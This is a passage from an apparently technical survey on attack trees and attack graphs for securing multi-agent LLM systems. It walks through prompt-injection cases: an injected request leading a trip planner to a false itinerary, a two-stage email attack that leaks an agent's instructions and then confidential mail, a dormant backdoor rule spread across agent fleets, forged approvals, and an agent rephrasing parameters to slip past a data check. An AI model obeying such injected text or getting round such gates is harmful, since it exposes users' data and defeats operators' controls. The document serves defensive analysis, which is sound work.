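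MATRA's tree for stolen data also has a gap. It requires the attacker to manipulate the agent and get the data out, so it omits an attacker who logs in to the database with a stolen credential. The company could reduce the risk through the agents to 3 and still have leaf c open. The hospital method covers conventional attacks from the beginning, so it would probably include this one.

The hospital study is also more useful on the links between agents. Its branch for orchestration errors includes inserted tasks, poisoned shared memory and agents that impersonate others. Four controls together lower the branch's score from 3.89 to 1.62 without changing its preconditions: a list of permitted tasks, a check on their order, integrity checks on data passed between stages, and signed replies from agents. On the desk, such controls would mainly hinder leaf d and the route through memory. They would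 not stop a tampered tool description from misleading the records agent during a task that the coordinator was authorised to assign.

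## Generating attack trees and attack graphs automatically

The support desk's tree has only eight leaves, so an analyst can redraw it by hand whenever an agent or a tool changes. Konsta, Spiga and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* that this work becomes tedious for large organisations. Some researchers automate it by describing the system as a list of facts and using a logic program to derive the possible attacks. Others use LLMs to write the trees from the system's source code.

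### How MulVAL derives an attack graph

MulVAL, an open-source program from 2005, derives attacks on computer networks from facts and rules. A fact might be that a certain web server runs a program with a known flaw. A rule has a conclusion and a list of conditions, such as that a user can read a file if the user owns the file and its owner has permission to read it. Rules contain variables, so this one covers every user and file.

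The program finds the rules whose conditions all hold, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. The record of these derivations is the attack graph. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) defines three kinds of node in such a graph. The original facts are leaves. Each use of a rule is an AND node, because all its conditions must hold, and each conclusion is an OR node, because several rules may lead to it.

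An attack tree has the same parts as the graph, but it repeats a conclusion for every step that uses it, while the graph shows the conclusion once, with an arrow to each of those steps. Other attack graphs have one node for each state of the whole system. These grow very quickly, since twenty true-or-false conditions give more than a million states. MulVAL avoids this by giving each fact its own node.

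### From an injected request to a false itinerary

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to multi-agent systems. Their facts record which agent receives the user's request, which agents send data to each other, which outside services each agent can reach, which model it runs on and which guardrails it lacks. They also record known weaknesses of each model. One of the rules that connect two agents is, in words:

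An agent is vulnerable to excessive agency if

- an agent that sends it data is vulnerable to prompt injection,
- its own model has a recorded weakness called "malicious external interaction", and
- it can contact the internet.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on a trip planner with three GPT-4o-mini agents. In the attack, a traveller asks for a cultural trip to Palermo, and the attacker inserts an instruction into the request.

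| Agent | What happens | Conditions for the rule, besides a recorded weakness of its model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| City selection | Passes on the instruction to rely on a certain travel blog | It receives the user's request and has no filter on its input | Vulnerable to prompt injection |
| Travel research | Reads the blog, where hidden text recommends a place the attacker chose | It receives data from the city agent and can reach the internet | Vulnerable to excessive agency |
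| Itinerary generation | Sends the traveller to that place | It receives data from the research agent and writes the final answer | Vulnerable to misinformation |

The resulting graph has 12 facts, three uses of rules and three conclusions. Its only route needs all 12 facts, so removing any one would block the attack.

A filter on the city agent's input would remove one of those facts, and the graph would then contain no attack. That result is too optimistic, partly because real filters let some attacks through. The research agent might also find the malicious blog in an ordinary web search, even if nobody had tampered with the traveller's request. ATAG's rules cannot derive that route, because they require the agent before the research agent to be vulnerable. The graph also has no leaf for how the attacker gets an instruction into someone else's request, which may be the hardest part of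 the attack.

### The email responder

The other test application answers a user's important emails. An orchestrator gives tasks to four agents, which fetch the mail, sort it into categories, set priorities and write replies. The attacker first uses an email to pressure the categorising agent into including its own instructions in its output, which the reply agent emails back. The attacker then uses those instructions to write a second email, disguised as an urgent work request, asking for details of recent confidential messages. The reply agent searches the mailbox and sends the details.

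ATAG's graph for this attack contains six conclusions, from prompt injection of the orchestrator to data leakage by the reply agent. The rule for data leakage requires the instructions to have leaked first. The demonstration followed that order, but an attacker who guessed how the responder worked could skip the first email. If a company stopped only the leak of instructions, its graph would no longer show the data leak, even though that leak might still be possible.

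Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured every vulnerability and attack path they had demonstrated. This is a weak test because they wrote the rules for those same attacks. The rules' conclusions, such as "vulnerable to malicious mail fetch", match individual steps in the attacks. A better test would apply the unchanged rules to a third application in which other people had found the attacks.

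The method is also sensitive to small errors in its input. In the published facts for the trip planner, the research agent appears as both "travelResearch" and "travelRsrch", presumably to save space. A logic program treats these names as two different agents. If the actual input had the same mismatch, the rule about excessive agency would not apply, and the program would find no attack.

### The vulnerability database and the path score

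ATAG gets its data on the models' weaknesses from a database that Gandhi and colleagues created because they found no standard catalogue of attacks on LLMs. At publication, the database had 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. Each record lists the attack, the model version, the tools the model could use, the kind of harm and, where known, the attack success rate. For example, an attack on Llama 3 8B through a poisoned document store has a recorded success rate of 64%.

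There are 44 records for 37 versions, so at least 30 versions have only one record. ATAG's rules need a recorded weakness for every agent they cover, so a model that nobody has tested looks safe. If a company moved the trip planner from GPT-4o-mini to a model released last month, ATAG would probably produce an empty graph. The success rates also come from older models, and such rates often do not carry over to a new one.

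To rank the attack paths, ATAG gives each conclusion a score:

score = highest, over the rules leading to it, of (the rule's own score × success rates of the weaknesses used × scores of earlier conclusions used)

If the three weaknesses in the trip planner had success rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 (invented numbers) and each rule had a score of 1, the false itinerary would score 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. This is the same calculation as for the desk's best single route.

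In the email responder, several conclusions depend on the prompt injection of the orchestrator, so its score enters the final product four times. If that score were 0.8, it would contribute 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 instead of 0.8, and the path would look much safer than it is. The database also has no success rate for one of the weaknesses on this path, the leak of the agent's instructions. Gandhi and colleagues do not report path scores for either application.

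ATAG also scores each agent by multiplying the success rates of attacks on its model by its number of connections. On the desk, this would give the coordinator, which exchanges messages with all three other agents, a higher score than the records agent, which can read every customer's data.

### Successors that read source code

*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) keeps MulVAL's logic engine but uses LLMs to produce the facts and rules, which removes much of the manual work. The graphs are meant to guide AI agents that test networks for weaknesses. The paper leaves measuring the accuracy of the generated security rules to future research. The logic engine applies wrong rules as well as correct ones, so an error can add an impossible attack to the graph or hide a real one.

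Other successors build a graph from the agent system itself. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a graph that links the agents, models and tools to records of each run, including goals, messages and tool results. An auditor can use the graph to trace how a run crossed a security boundary. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) uses only source code. For each sensitive operation, it collects evidence about where the input came from, which trust boundaries it crossed and which checks and privileges applied.

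In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) also test the paths they find. Their program draws a graph of an agent, with functions, tools and memory as nodes and calls and data flows as arrows, and marks possible weaknesses and existing guardrails. It then searches for paths that start where outsiders can supply text and end at dangerous operations, such as running code. It found 70 paths in five widely used coding agents, and tests on the running software confirmed 44 vulnerabilities.

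One of these agents, Goose, had possible weaknesses at 303 nodes but only 12 paths, while Aider had 60 such nodes and 19 paths. The number of possible weaknesses was therefore a poor indicator of how many routes an attacker had into each agent.

Because agents call the same tools repeatedly, the search finds many overlapping paths. Lv and colleagues group paths that share the same entry point, dangerous operation and weaknesses, and keep one from each group. This saves time when the aim is to confirm that an attack works. It could mislead someone choosing defences, however, because a check in the middle of the kept path might leave another path in the group open.

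### ThreatForest: trees written by LLM agents

*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that writes attack trees from an application's source code. The paper calls the system multi-agent because several LLM agents share this work. The application being analysed may contain no agents.

The work proceeds in six steps:

1. A scanner agent reads the code and settings and describes the application's technology, services, logins and data flows.
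2. A threat agent writes a list of threats, each naming an attacker, the access they have, what they can do and the harm that results.
3. For each threat, a tree agent splits the attacker's goal into AND nodes, OR nodes and single steps.
4. A small language model compares each step with the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and picks the one whose description is most similar.
5. A mitigation agent proposes a countermeasure for each technique.
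6. Ordinary software adds probabilities and compiles the report.

Ordinary software checks the output after the scanner, the threat agent, the tree-building stage and the report. For example, it verifies that each threat refers to a component the scanner found and that every node in a tree has a valid parent. If a check fails, the agent tries again, up to a fixed limit. These checks catch malformed trees but cannot detect an OR node that should be an AND node.

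People can correct the scanner's description, answer an interviewer agent's questions about the application, and review the threats, removing false ones and adding missing ones. They do all this before any tree exists, so a branch missing from a tree would have to be caught in a later check.

Leo and colleagues tested ThreatForest on seven sample applications: car manufacturing, identity federation (logins shared between organisations), a generative-AI chatbot, healthcare analytics, access management, meeting transcription and travel booking. It generated an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. They compared ThreatForest with a single agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had to produce everything in one answer.

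| Average per application | ThreatForest | Single model call |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Share of technique matches judged defensible | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Quality of countermeasures | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps | 240 | 87 |
| Different ATT&CK techniques | 89 | About 29 |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

On the quality scale, 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good. The single call did better on three of the four quality measures at about a sixth of the cost, while ThreatForest produced far more steps and trees of more even depth. The gap was largest in matching steps to techniques. The small model in ThreatForest's step 4 compares only wording, and in one tree it matched "insider holds database permissions" to a technique for running code on cloud servers. In the single call, Claude chose the techniques itself. The raters that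 judged the matches were also Claude models, which may have favoured the single call.

ThreatForest builds each tree separately, so a stolen role that serves two threats appears in both trees. The 240 steps therefore do not mean that it found almost three times as many attacks. Every application also received exactly 12 threats, which looks more like a target than a count of the threats present. The chatbot got only nine trees, so at least three of its threats had none.

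Before using the trees in a calculation, an analyst should check what their links mean. Leo and colleagues define the tree as a goal split into subgoals, but their worked example runs forward in time, from the insider's permissions to the export of the data. They also treat each path from the root to a leaf as a complete attack, which is correct for a chain of events but not for a goal with an AND node. In the desk's tree, the path from the root to leaf e contains only the outgoing mail, not the steps that fetch the records.

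The probabilities need similar caution because they depend partly on how closely a step's wording matches an ATT&CK technique, and a close match is only weak evidence that an attacker would succeed.

### What LLM raters can show about missing routes

Three LLM raters scored the quality of every item, each with a different focus, such as whether the content fitted the application. A fourth model then looked for defects and could lower a score but not raise it. The three raters agreed well. A model from a different family rescored a small sample, and 97.6% of its quality ratings were within one level of the panel's.

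LLM raters can detect technically incorrect steps, services the application does not use, and countermeasures that are too vague. Agreement between raters shows that they apply the scale consistently. It is much weaker evidence that a tree includes every route, because a rater can only mark a tree down for a missing route if it identifies that route itself, and LLMs trained on similar texts may all miss the same one.

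The raters also judged the trees against the scanner's description of the application. If the scanner had overlooked a database, they would probably not have noticed that it was missing from the trees. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that the raters and the generator may share blind spots, and they send the ratings to human experts for review, but the published scores come from the panel itself.

To measure how many routes a generator misses, researchers need attacks they know about from another source. *GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used four published attacks on cars, including one on a Jeep Cherokee, to test LLM-written attack graphs. For each attack, the researchers removed all reports of it from the generator's reference material and hid the car's make and model. In 320 runs, eight LLMs could produce the general course of an attack but needed human experts for the technical details.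 An LLM also judged these results, but it could compare them with a known attack.

In tests by Lv and colleagues, AgentLens found 15 of 20 publicly known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the previous section. Claude Opus 4.6 on its own found none in one run and two in each of two others. With only 20 cases, AgentLens's true detection rate could be anywhere from 53% to 89%, and its model's training data may have included descriptions of some of the vulnerabilities. The five coding agents had no comparable list of known vulnerabilities, and Lv and colleagues say they cannot establish how many remain undiscovered.

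### When a system needs a graph

An attack tree works well for one goal and a modest number of routes. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) explains that attack trees contain no cycles because their AND and OR nodes pass values upwards to the root. Agent systems often do contain cycles, for example when two agents message each other repeatedly or when an agent reads a memory that its own earlier output has changed. Many goals may also share the same steps, which separate trees would repeat, as ThreatForest's do.

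Suppose the desk's company lets the records agent save notes to shared memory and lets the mail agent read them, so that it can recognise returning customers. This adds two steps:

- **x:** the records agent writes the attacker's text to memory.
- **y:** the mail agent obeys text it finds there.

Let M mean that the mail agent follows the attacker's text, S that shared memory contains it, and R that the records agent follows it. The rules are:

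M = m OR (S AND y)

S = (M AND w) OR (R AND x)

R = (M AND d) OR (S AND r) OR t

Each of these facts can now help bring about the others. An analyst cannot calculate M without S, or S without M and R, so the bottom-up method cannot start.

The same problem occurs in ordinary networks. In Matthews and colleagues' example, an attacker can take over an office computer through a malicious website and use it to reach the company's web server, or take over the web server first and use it to attack the office computer. According to *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016), some researchers break such cycles by deleting possible attack steps. Matthews and colleagues object that a deleted step may be an attacker's first way into a machine. Their method calculates the probabilities without changing the graph, and they estimate that it can handle networks of at least 750 machines with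 five vulnerabilities each.

### Unfolding the graph for one goal

An analyst can still turn a graph with cycles into a tree by choosing one goal and working backwards. The analyst places the rules that lead to each fact below it, and each rule's conditions below the rule. A branch ends when it needs a fact that already appears above it, because an attacker cannot rely on a fact to establish it for the first time.

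Suppose the attacker wants to control the mail agent, perhaps to misdirect other customers' complaints. The unfolded tree is:

- The mail agent follows the attacker's text (OR)
  - It obeys text in a mail: **m**
  - It obeys text in memory (AND): **y**, and
    - Memory contains the text (OR)
      - The mail agent wrote it: *ends here, because it needs M*
      - The records agent wrote it (AND): **x**, and
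        - The records agent follows the text (OR)
          - It came through the coordinator: *ends here, because it needs M*
          - It came from memory: *ends here, because it needs S*
          - It came in a tampered tool description: **t**

There are two routes, {m} and {t, x, y}. The second would be easy to miss because it starts with the database tool's supplier and ends at the agent that reads the mail. A filter on incoming mail would not affect it.

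For the earlier goal of making the records agent follow the attacker's text, the same procedure still gives {t}, {m, d} and {m, w, r}, so the circle adds no route to that goal. Each of the steps d, w, r, x and y occurs in a route to at least one of the two goals, so deleting any of them to break the circle would leave out a real attack.

Unfolding an attack graph into a tree keeps every route to the chosen goal, but the tree can be much larger than the graph. If an attack has ten stages and there are two ways to get from each stage to the next, the graph needs 20 rule nodes, while the tree contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of the starting point. An analyst has to label these copies as the same event, or the probabilities will be wrong.

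The tree also hides what a step contributes to other goals. Step t appears in the trees for both the records agent and the mail agent, so either tree alone shows only part of the benefit of preventing it. It is therefore useful to keep the graph as the main record and unfold a tree from it when the company has a question about a particular goal.

The tree also leaves out repetition, because it contains r and x only once. Text in shared memory may reach the records agent again with each new case, which gives the attacker another try at r. If the company deletes the text while the records agent still has it in its context, the agent may write it back. MulVAL's graph does not represent this repetition either, because a fact stays true once the program has derived it.

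A graph of whole states can include both the deletion and the return of the text. For the desk, it would need eight states, one for each combination of M, S and R, with arrows for cleaning as well as for attacks. The graph would show that if the company empties the memory while the records agent still follows the text, x can restore the text to memory. The company would have to clear the memory and restart both agents together.

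## Choosing which trust boundaries to harden

A company can rarely fix every weakness at once, so it needs to know which few changes would block the most routes. The support desk's tree is small enough for an analyst to find every minimal cut set by hand and then compare the controls that could achieve one.

### Sets of steps that block every route

A cut set must include at least one leaf from each of the desk's seven routes: {m, d, e}, {m, d, f}, {m, w, r, e}, {m, w, r, f}, {t, e}, {t, f} and {c}. The analyst can find the minimal ones in four steps:

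1. The route {c} has only one leaf, so every cut set contains c.
2. The other six routes all need an exit, either e or f. Preventing both exits gives {c, e, f}.
3. If an exit stays open, the company has to stop the records agent from fetching the records. A tampered tool description can cause this by itself, so the set must contain t.
4. That leaves the routes that start with a mail. Preventing m blocks them all, which gives {c, t, m}. Otherwise the company must prevent d and also either w or r, which gives {c, t, d, w} and {c, t, d, r}.

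*Trust a Few* (2026) calls such sets minimal hitting sets, because each one "hits" every minimal attack. It also warns that the term "minimal cut set" can cause confusion. In fault-tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how a machine can fail, the term means a smallest set of events that together cause the failure. That corresponds to a route on the desk, so an analyst who entered the desk's tree into fault-tree software would get seven "cut sets" instead of four.

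The number of leaves in a cut set is a poor guide to how hard the set is to achieve. The set {c, t, m} has only three leaves, but no known filter prevents m completely, so the company could not rely on that set.

### From steps to controls

A company buys controls, and one control may stop several leaves. The table uses the desk's invented probabilities and costs.

| Control | Boundary | Effect on the leaves | Probability at the root | Cheapest remaining attack |
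|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.227 | $300 |
| Filter for hidden text | Outside mail to the mail agent | Halves m | 0.146 | $300 |
| Check on memory writes | Mail agent to shared memory | Stops w | 0.190 | $300 |
| Check that blocks other customers' data in outgoing mail | Reply agent to outside mail | Stops e | 0.135 | $350 |
| The same check, plus removal of links | Both exits | Stops e and f | 0.02 | $3,000 |
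| Database check that limits each query to the customer who opened the ticket | Records agent to database | Stops d, r and t | 0.02 | $3,000 |

The database check sits on a boundary that none of the three leaves crosses. The records agent may still follow the attacker's instructions, but the database refuses the query, so d, r and t no longer lead to another customer's records. The check on memory writes helps much less because the attacker can still send a direct request through the coordinator.

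The remaining 0.02 in the last two rows comes from leaf c, the stolen credential, which neither defence affects. The company could reduce c by accepting the credential only from the desk's own server. If it did this first, the root value would fall only from 0.227 to 0.212. Once the database check is in place, the same measure would address all the risk left in the tree.

The database check is safest when the database itself enforces it, through the single-customer credentials described earlier. If the check ran inside the supplier's tool, a malicious tool could skip it. If it ran in a separate program in front of the database, that program would still hold a credential that opens every record, and a thief could steal it.

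The figure of 0.02 for the database check also assumes that the attacker's text takes effect during the attacker's own ticket. Text in shared memory or a tampered tool description could instead take effect when the victim writes in. The database would then release the victim's record, as it should, and the agents could send it to the attacker. In the worst case, the check would stop only d, and the root would be 0.140. The checks on both exits would catch this theft, so they are worth having as well, even though either defence looks sufficient in the table.

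### Why rankings of the steps disagree

An analyst who wants to rank the leaves can choose between several importance measures, and they give different answers. Birnbaum importance, named after the statistician Zygmunt Birnbaum, is the difference that a leaf makes when it goes from certain failure to certain success:

B(leaf) = P(root if the leaf works) − P(root if it fails)

The root's sensitivity is 0.902 − 0.192 = 0.710 to the tampered tool description (t) and 0.609 − 0.064 = 0.545 to the hidden text in a mail (m). Preventing a leaf reduces the root's probability by the leaf's current probability times this sensitivity. Eliminating m therefore reduces it by 0.3 × 0.545 ≈ 0.163, while eliminating t reduces it by only about 0.035, because t has a probability of 0.05.

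Another measure is Fussell-Vesely importance, which *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) defines as the share of the total probability of failure attributable to one event. For the desk, this is the share of successful thefts in which at least one complete route containing the leaf works.

| Leaf | Birnbaum importance | Root if the company prevents the leaf | Fussell-Vesely importance |
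|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.545 | 0.064 | 77% |
| e | 0.115 | 0.135 | 83% |
| d | 0.176 | 0.140 | 59% |
| w | 0.063 | 0.190 | 36% |
| r | 0.075 | 0.190 | 36% |
| t | 0.710 | 0.192 | 20% |
| f | 0.046 | 0.204 | 52% |
| c | 0.788 | 0.212 | 9% |

A different leaf ranks highest in each column. Outgoing mail, e, occurs in the largest share of thefts, but preventing it helps less than preventing m because the attacker can often use a link instead.

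The third column is the most useful for deciding what to fix now, but Birnbaum importance is better for deciding what to watch. If news of a break-in at the tool supplier raised t from 0.05 to 0.5, the root probability would rise to 0.547, and a company that had dismissed t as a small risk would need to act the same day.

None of these measures captures the effect of preventing several leaves together. Preventing e alone removes 0.092 and preventing f alone removes 0.023, but preventing both removes 0.207. A company that ranked the leaves and bought controls from the top of the list might never consider f.

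### Choosing controls on a budget

To close every route as cheaply as possible, the company has to solve a weighted hitting-set problem. It looks for the set of controls X that minimises

Σ over controls in X of (cost + v × lost usefulness)

on the condition that every route contains at least one leaf that some control in X prevents. Lost usefulness could be the percentage of legitimate tickets that the agents can no longer handle, and v the yearly cost of having staff handle one percent of tickets. With v = $5,000 and other invented figures, the choice looks like this:

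| Control | Leaves prevented | Cost per year | Tickets passed to staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing mail check | e | $20,000 | 3% | $35,000 |
| Link removal | f | $5,000 | 1% | $10,000 |
| Database check | d, r, t | $30,000 | 2% | $40,000 |
| Check on memory writes | w | $10,000 | 2% | $20,000 |
| Credential restricted to the desk's server | c | $10,000 | 0% | $10,000 |
| Filter for hidden text | Half of m | $5,000 | 4% | $25,000 |

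Two combinations of defences close every route without buying anything unnecessary. Both include the restricted credential, with either the checks on both exits or the database check. The exit checks are cheaper by cost alone, at $35,000 against $40,000, but the database check is cheaper once the company counts the extra work for its staff, at $50,000 against $55,000.

This calculation leaves out the filter, because the filter makes a step less likely without preventing it. A company with a fixed budget can include it by minimising the probability at the root instead. With $35,000, the best purchase is the filter and the restricted credential, which reduce that probability to 0.128. The outgoing mail check costs the same and reduces it to 0.135. But if an attacker learns to get past the filter, the probability rises back to 0.212, and the mail check would have been better. For another $5,000,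 the company could buy the database check.

The desk has six possible controls and therefore only 64 combinations, so an analyst can try them all. Choosing controls is harder for larger systems. Jha, Sheyner and Wing proved in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* that finding the smallest set of security measures that makes a network safe is as hard as the NP-complete problem of finding a smallest hitting set. They offer a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the measure that blocks the most remaining attacks and has a proven limit on how far its answer can be from the best one.

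According to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), researchers commonly treat hardening attack graphs as an optimisation problem with a limited budget. *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019) starts with every countermeasure in place and removes one at a time until the plan fits the budget, using an estimate of the risk each further removal would add. On the desk, this would make the value of closing both exits visible from the start, whereas a method that adds one control at a time could miss it.

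Another option is to ask a language model which controls to choose. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude descriptions of attack graphs and asked each to choose controls for four budgets. Their choices were nearly optimal on the four smallest graphs but clearly worse than optimal on larger ones.

A company that has not settled its budget can calculate the best result for each level of spending. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* does this for a theft from a bank account. In one version, the cheapest attack costs 80 units if the defender spends nothing, 90 if the defender spends 20, and 140 if the defender spends 50. Earlier work calculated only the last figure, which assumes an unlimited budget. In another version, the best plan does not include requiring a strong password at any budget.

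### When every route shares the same steps

No single step blocks every route on the desk. In some attacks, though, every route depends on the same conditions. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, analyses one that targets a whole fleet of agents. Matsuoka calls it "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an apparently loyal army against those it protected. Many agents carry the same hidden rule, and a later message activates it. Six conditions are necessary whatever the route:

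| Symbol | Condition |
|---|---|
| I | A malicious rule is present in the agents |
| D | The rule stays dormant and survives until the attacker needs it |
| T | Something the agents read activates it |
| A | The software around the model lets the agents take the harmful action |
| W | An important target is within reach of that action |
| U | Detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage |

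Four more conditions describe how the attack reaches many agents:

- **R_I:** a common model or add-on distributes the rule before release.
- **R_S:** the attacker plants the rule after release, in memory or settings.
- **R_T:** the activating message reaches many agents.
- **R_P:** compromised agents pass the attack to one another.

If C stands for all six necessary conditions together, there are three routes:

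- Planted before release: C AND R_I AND R_T
- Planted after release: C AND R_S AND R_T
- Spread between agents: C AND R_P

Taking out the shared parts gives one formula:

Attack = C AND ((R_T AND (R_I OR R_S)) OR R_P)

Preventing any one of the six conditions in C makes the formula false, so each is a minimal cut set by itself. A defender who cannot be sure of preventing any of them must prevent R_P and either R_T or both R_I and R_S, which gives two more minimal cut sets, {R_T, R_P} and {R_I, R_S, R_P}. A company that only scans new models for hidden rules addresses R_I and leaves the other two routes open.

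Matsuoka adds that some of these cuts are much easier to enforce than others. Ruling out I, D or T means finding a hidden rule, or recognising its trigger, somewhere in a model's weights or a large memory. Ordinary software can deny an action, keep a target out of reach or protect the backups without knowing whether a rule exists. These software cuts hold only if every action passes through the gate. A stolen credential like the desk's leaf c would add a route that avoids A.

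Matsuoka found no public record of the complete attack, but parts of it have happened. In July 2025, an official release of Amazon's Q Developer coding extension included an instruction to destroy users' files and cloud resources. The instruction failed because of a syntax error, not because any control denied the action.

### A fooled reviewer and a blocked action

A gate outside the model should still work when the agents before it have failed. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system with four roles. A Supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order, a Researcher retrieves documents, a Validator reviews the task and approves or rejects it, and an Executor changes records in a test database made from the headers of 1,000 emails. Only the Researcher and the Validator use a language model, Gemma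 4 31B.

The Executor can apply two checks. One requires a signed token that is valid for one task and one use. The other is a policy check that independently determines whether the requested action is permitted.

The researchers ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times in each condition, with two attacks. In memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that forged an approval. The routine held the signing key, so it also forged a valid token. In agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a false statement that someone had already approved the task.

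Two rates measure the Validator's failures and the system's failures separately. The judgment bypass rate is the share of unsafe tasks on which the attack gets past the Validator's review, and the unsafe action rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carries out.

| Attack | Executor's checks | Judgment bypass rate | Unsafe action rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
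| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The experiment assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded and tests whether the last boundary holds, which is what a company needs to know about a cut set. It doesn't measure how often an attacker could poison a memory, because the forging routine never reviews anything and the bypass rate is therefore 100% by design.

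Safin and colleagues then removed the Executor's checks one at a time, in a single run of 60 memory-poisoning trials for each condition. The token check alone gave the same results as no checks, while the policy check alone gave the same results as both together. The attacker had the signing key and could produce valid tokens, so only the policy check could block the attack. Tokens could still stop an attacker without the key, but the experiment did not test that case.

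The policy check might have worked so well because its rules came from the same labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks, so they repeated the test with a short handwritten list of permitted actions and resources that did not use the labels. The unsafe action rate stayed at 0% for both attacks, and the system blocked 46.3% of safe tasks under hijacking, close to the earlier 49.1%. This is better evidence, although the same team wrote the list and the tasks, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks.

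Hijacking never caused an unsafe action, even without the checks, but it made the Validator reject about half of the legitimate tasks. The Executor's checks cannot prevent these rejections because they apply only after approval. The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% was probably due to chance, as the error margins overlap.

Adding a filter called the Observer helped. It is another call to the same model, and it removes claims of prior approval from the Researcher's summary before the Validator reads it.

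| Under hijacking, with the Executor's checks on | Without the Observer | With the Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks blocked | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Safe tasks completed | 50.9% | 92.6% |
| Judgment bypass rate | 0% | 4.2% |
| Unsafe action rate | 0% | 0% |

The Observer removed the false claim in 97.2% of hijacked trials and took nothing out of clean documents. But the obvious forgeries had made the Validator more likely to reject tasks, and once they were removed it approved about 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks, which the policy check then blocked. Enforcing that check made it safe to use the Observer, which made the system more useful. The forged approvals were conspicuous, so subtler ones might get past the Observer more often.

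### What a data check blocks besides attacks

The policy check in that experiment covered only an action and its scope. The desk's outgoing mail check is harder because it must identify whose data a message contains. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a gate that does both kinds of checking and makes its decisions without a language model. It accepts an action only if the operator has allowed the tool or the surrounding software has recorded a real approval for the action's exact parameters. It also keeps a record of text that agents have read and checks for copies of it in requests that cross a protected boundary.

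In 12 business scenarios, such as refunds and mailbox clean-ups, the researchers varied how many tools the operator had allowed in advance:

| Tools allowed in advance | Requests denied | Denied for lack of authority | Denied because of data or paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 28 | 5 | 23 |
| Only those each scenario needs | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| None | 19 | 11 | 8 |

These counts measure denied requests rather than prevented attacks, because an agent may try several times. They show that when permissions are broad, most denials come from the data check. That check has a serious weakness. In one scenario, it denied a request to delete mail permanently, but the agent then rewrote the parameters. The copied text no longer matched, and the agent was able to call the deletion tool, which was a harmless stand-in.

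Without AGATE, attacks with an openly suspicious story achieved their aim in 12 of 46 runs, and attacks in routine wording did so in 23 of 52. There is no equivalent rate with AGATE on. In an earlier test, agents made the call the attacker wanted in all 12 business scenarios on a platform where AGATE could only record, and in 2 of 12 on a platform where it could block. One of those two calls was the legitimate task. The platforms also differed in other ways, so AGATE may account for only part of the difference in results.

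The evidence that AGATE interferes with ordinary work is clearer. It denied at least one request in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight denials, five involved legitimate reuse of text, two came from confusing files with similar names, and one correctly applied the operator's rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed because of these denials.

For the desk, e = 0 is therefore optimistic if the outgoing check only searches for copied data. An agent could write a date of birth in words, and the search might miss it. In a stronger design, the reply agent would write the general text and ordinary software would fill in personal details, using only the record of the customer who opened the ticket. The reply agent's context would also have to exclude every other customer's record.

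### When the needed text and the attack arrive together

Enforced rules work best when the company knows in advance which actions a task requires, but some tasks depend on instructions that the agent finds along the way. In a test case from *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026), a user with 1,810 in the bank asks an agent to send Alice everything except the amount needed for an electricity bill. The bill is available through a web page that also contains an attacker's instruction to enter the user's bank details on a fake site.

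The detector PIGuard flagged the attack and hid the whole page. The agent then guessed that the bill was 100 and sent Alice 1,710, which left too little for the actual bill of 156.90. DRIFT, which checks actions against rules and an expected sequence of tools, let the agent disclose the bank details, and the transfer never happened. With ATrust, the agent ignored the attack, found the bill and sent the correct 1,653.10.

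ATrust uses a small language model trained to divide each tool result into pieces and keep only those relevant to the task. It uses the pieces it keeps to judge later results. For example, once the agent has learned that a login requires a code, a message containing the code becomes relevant. The model drops harmless advertisements along with attacks because it doesn't need to decide whether a piece is malicious.

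Zhang and Lu compared the defences on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has fairly standard tasks, while tasks in AgentDyn often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from outside. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
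| None | 46.7% | 61.3% | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| CaMeL (enforced rules) | 0% | 33.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT (enforced rules) | 1.7% | 62.0% | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| AuthGraph (enforced rules) | 1.0% | 58.0% | 2.0% | 47.0% |
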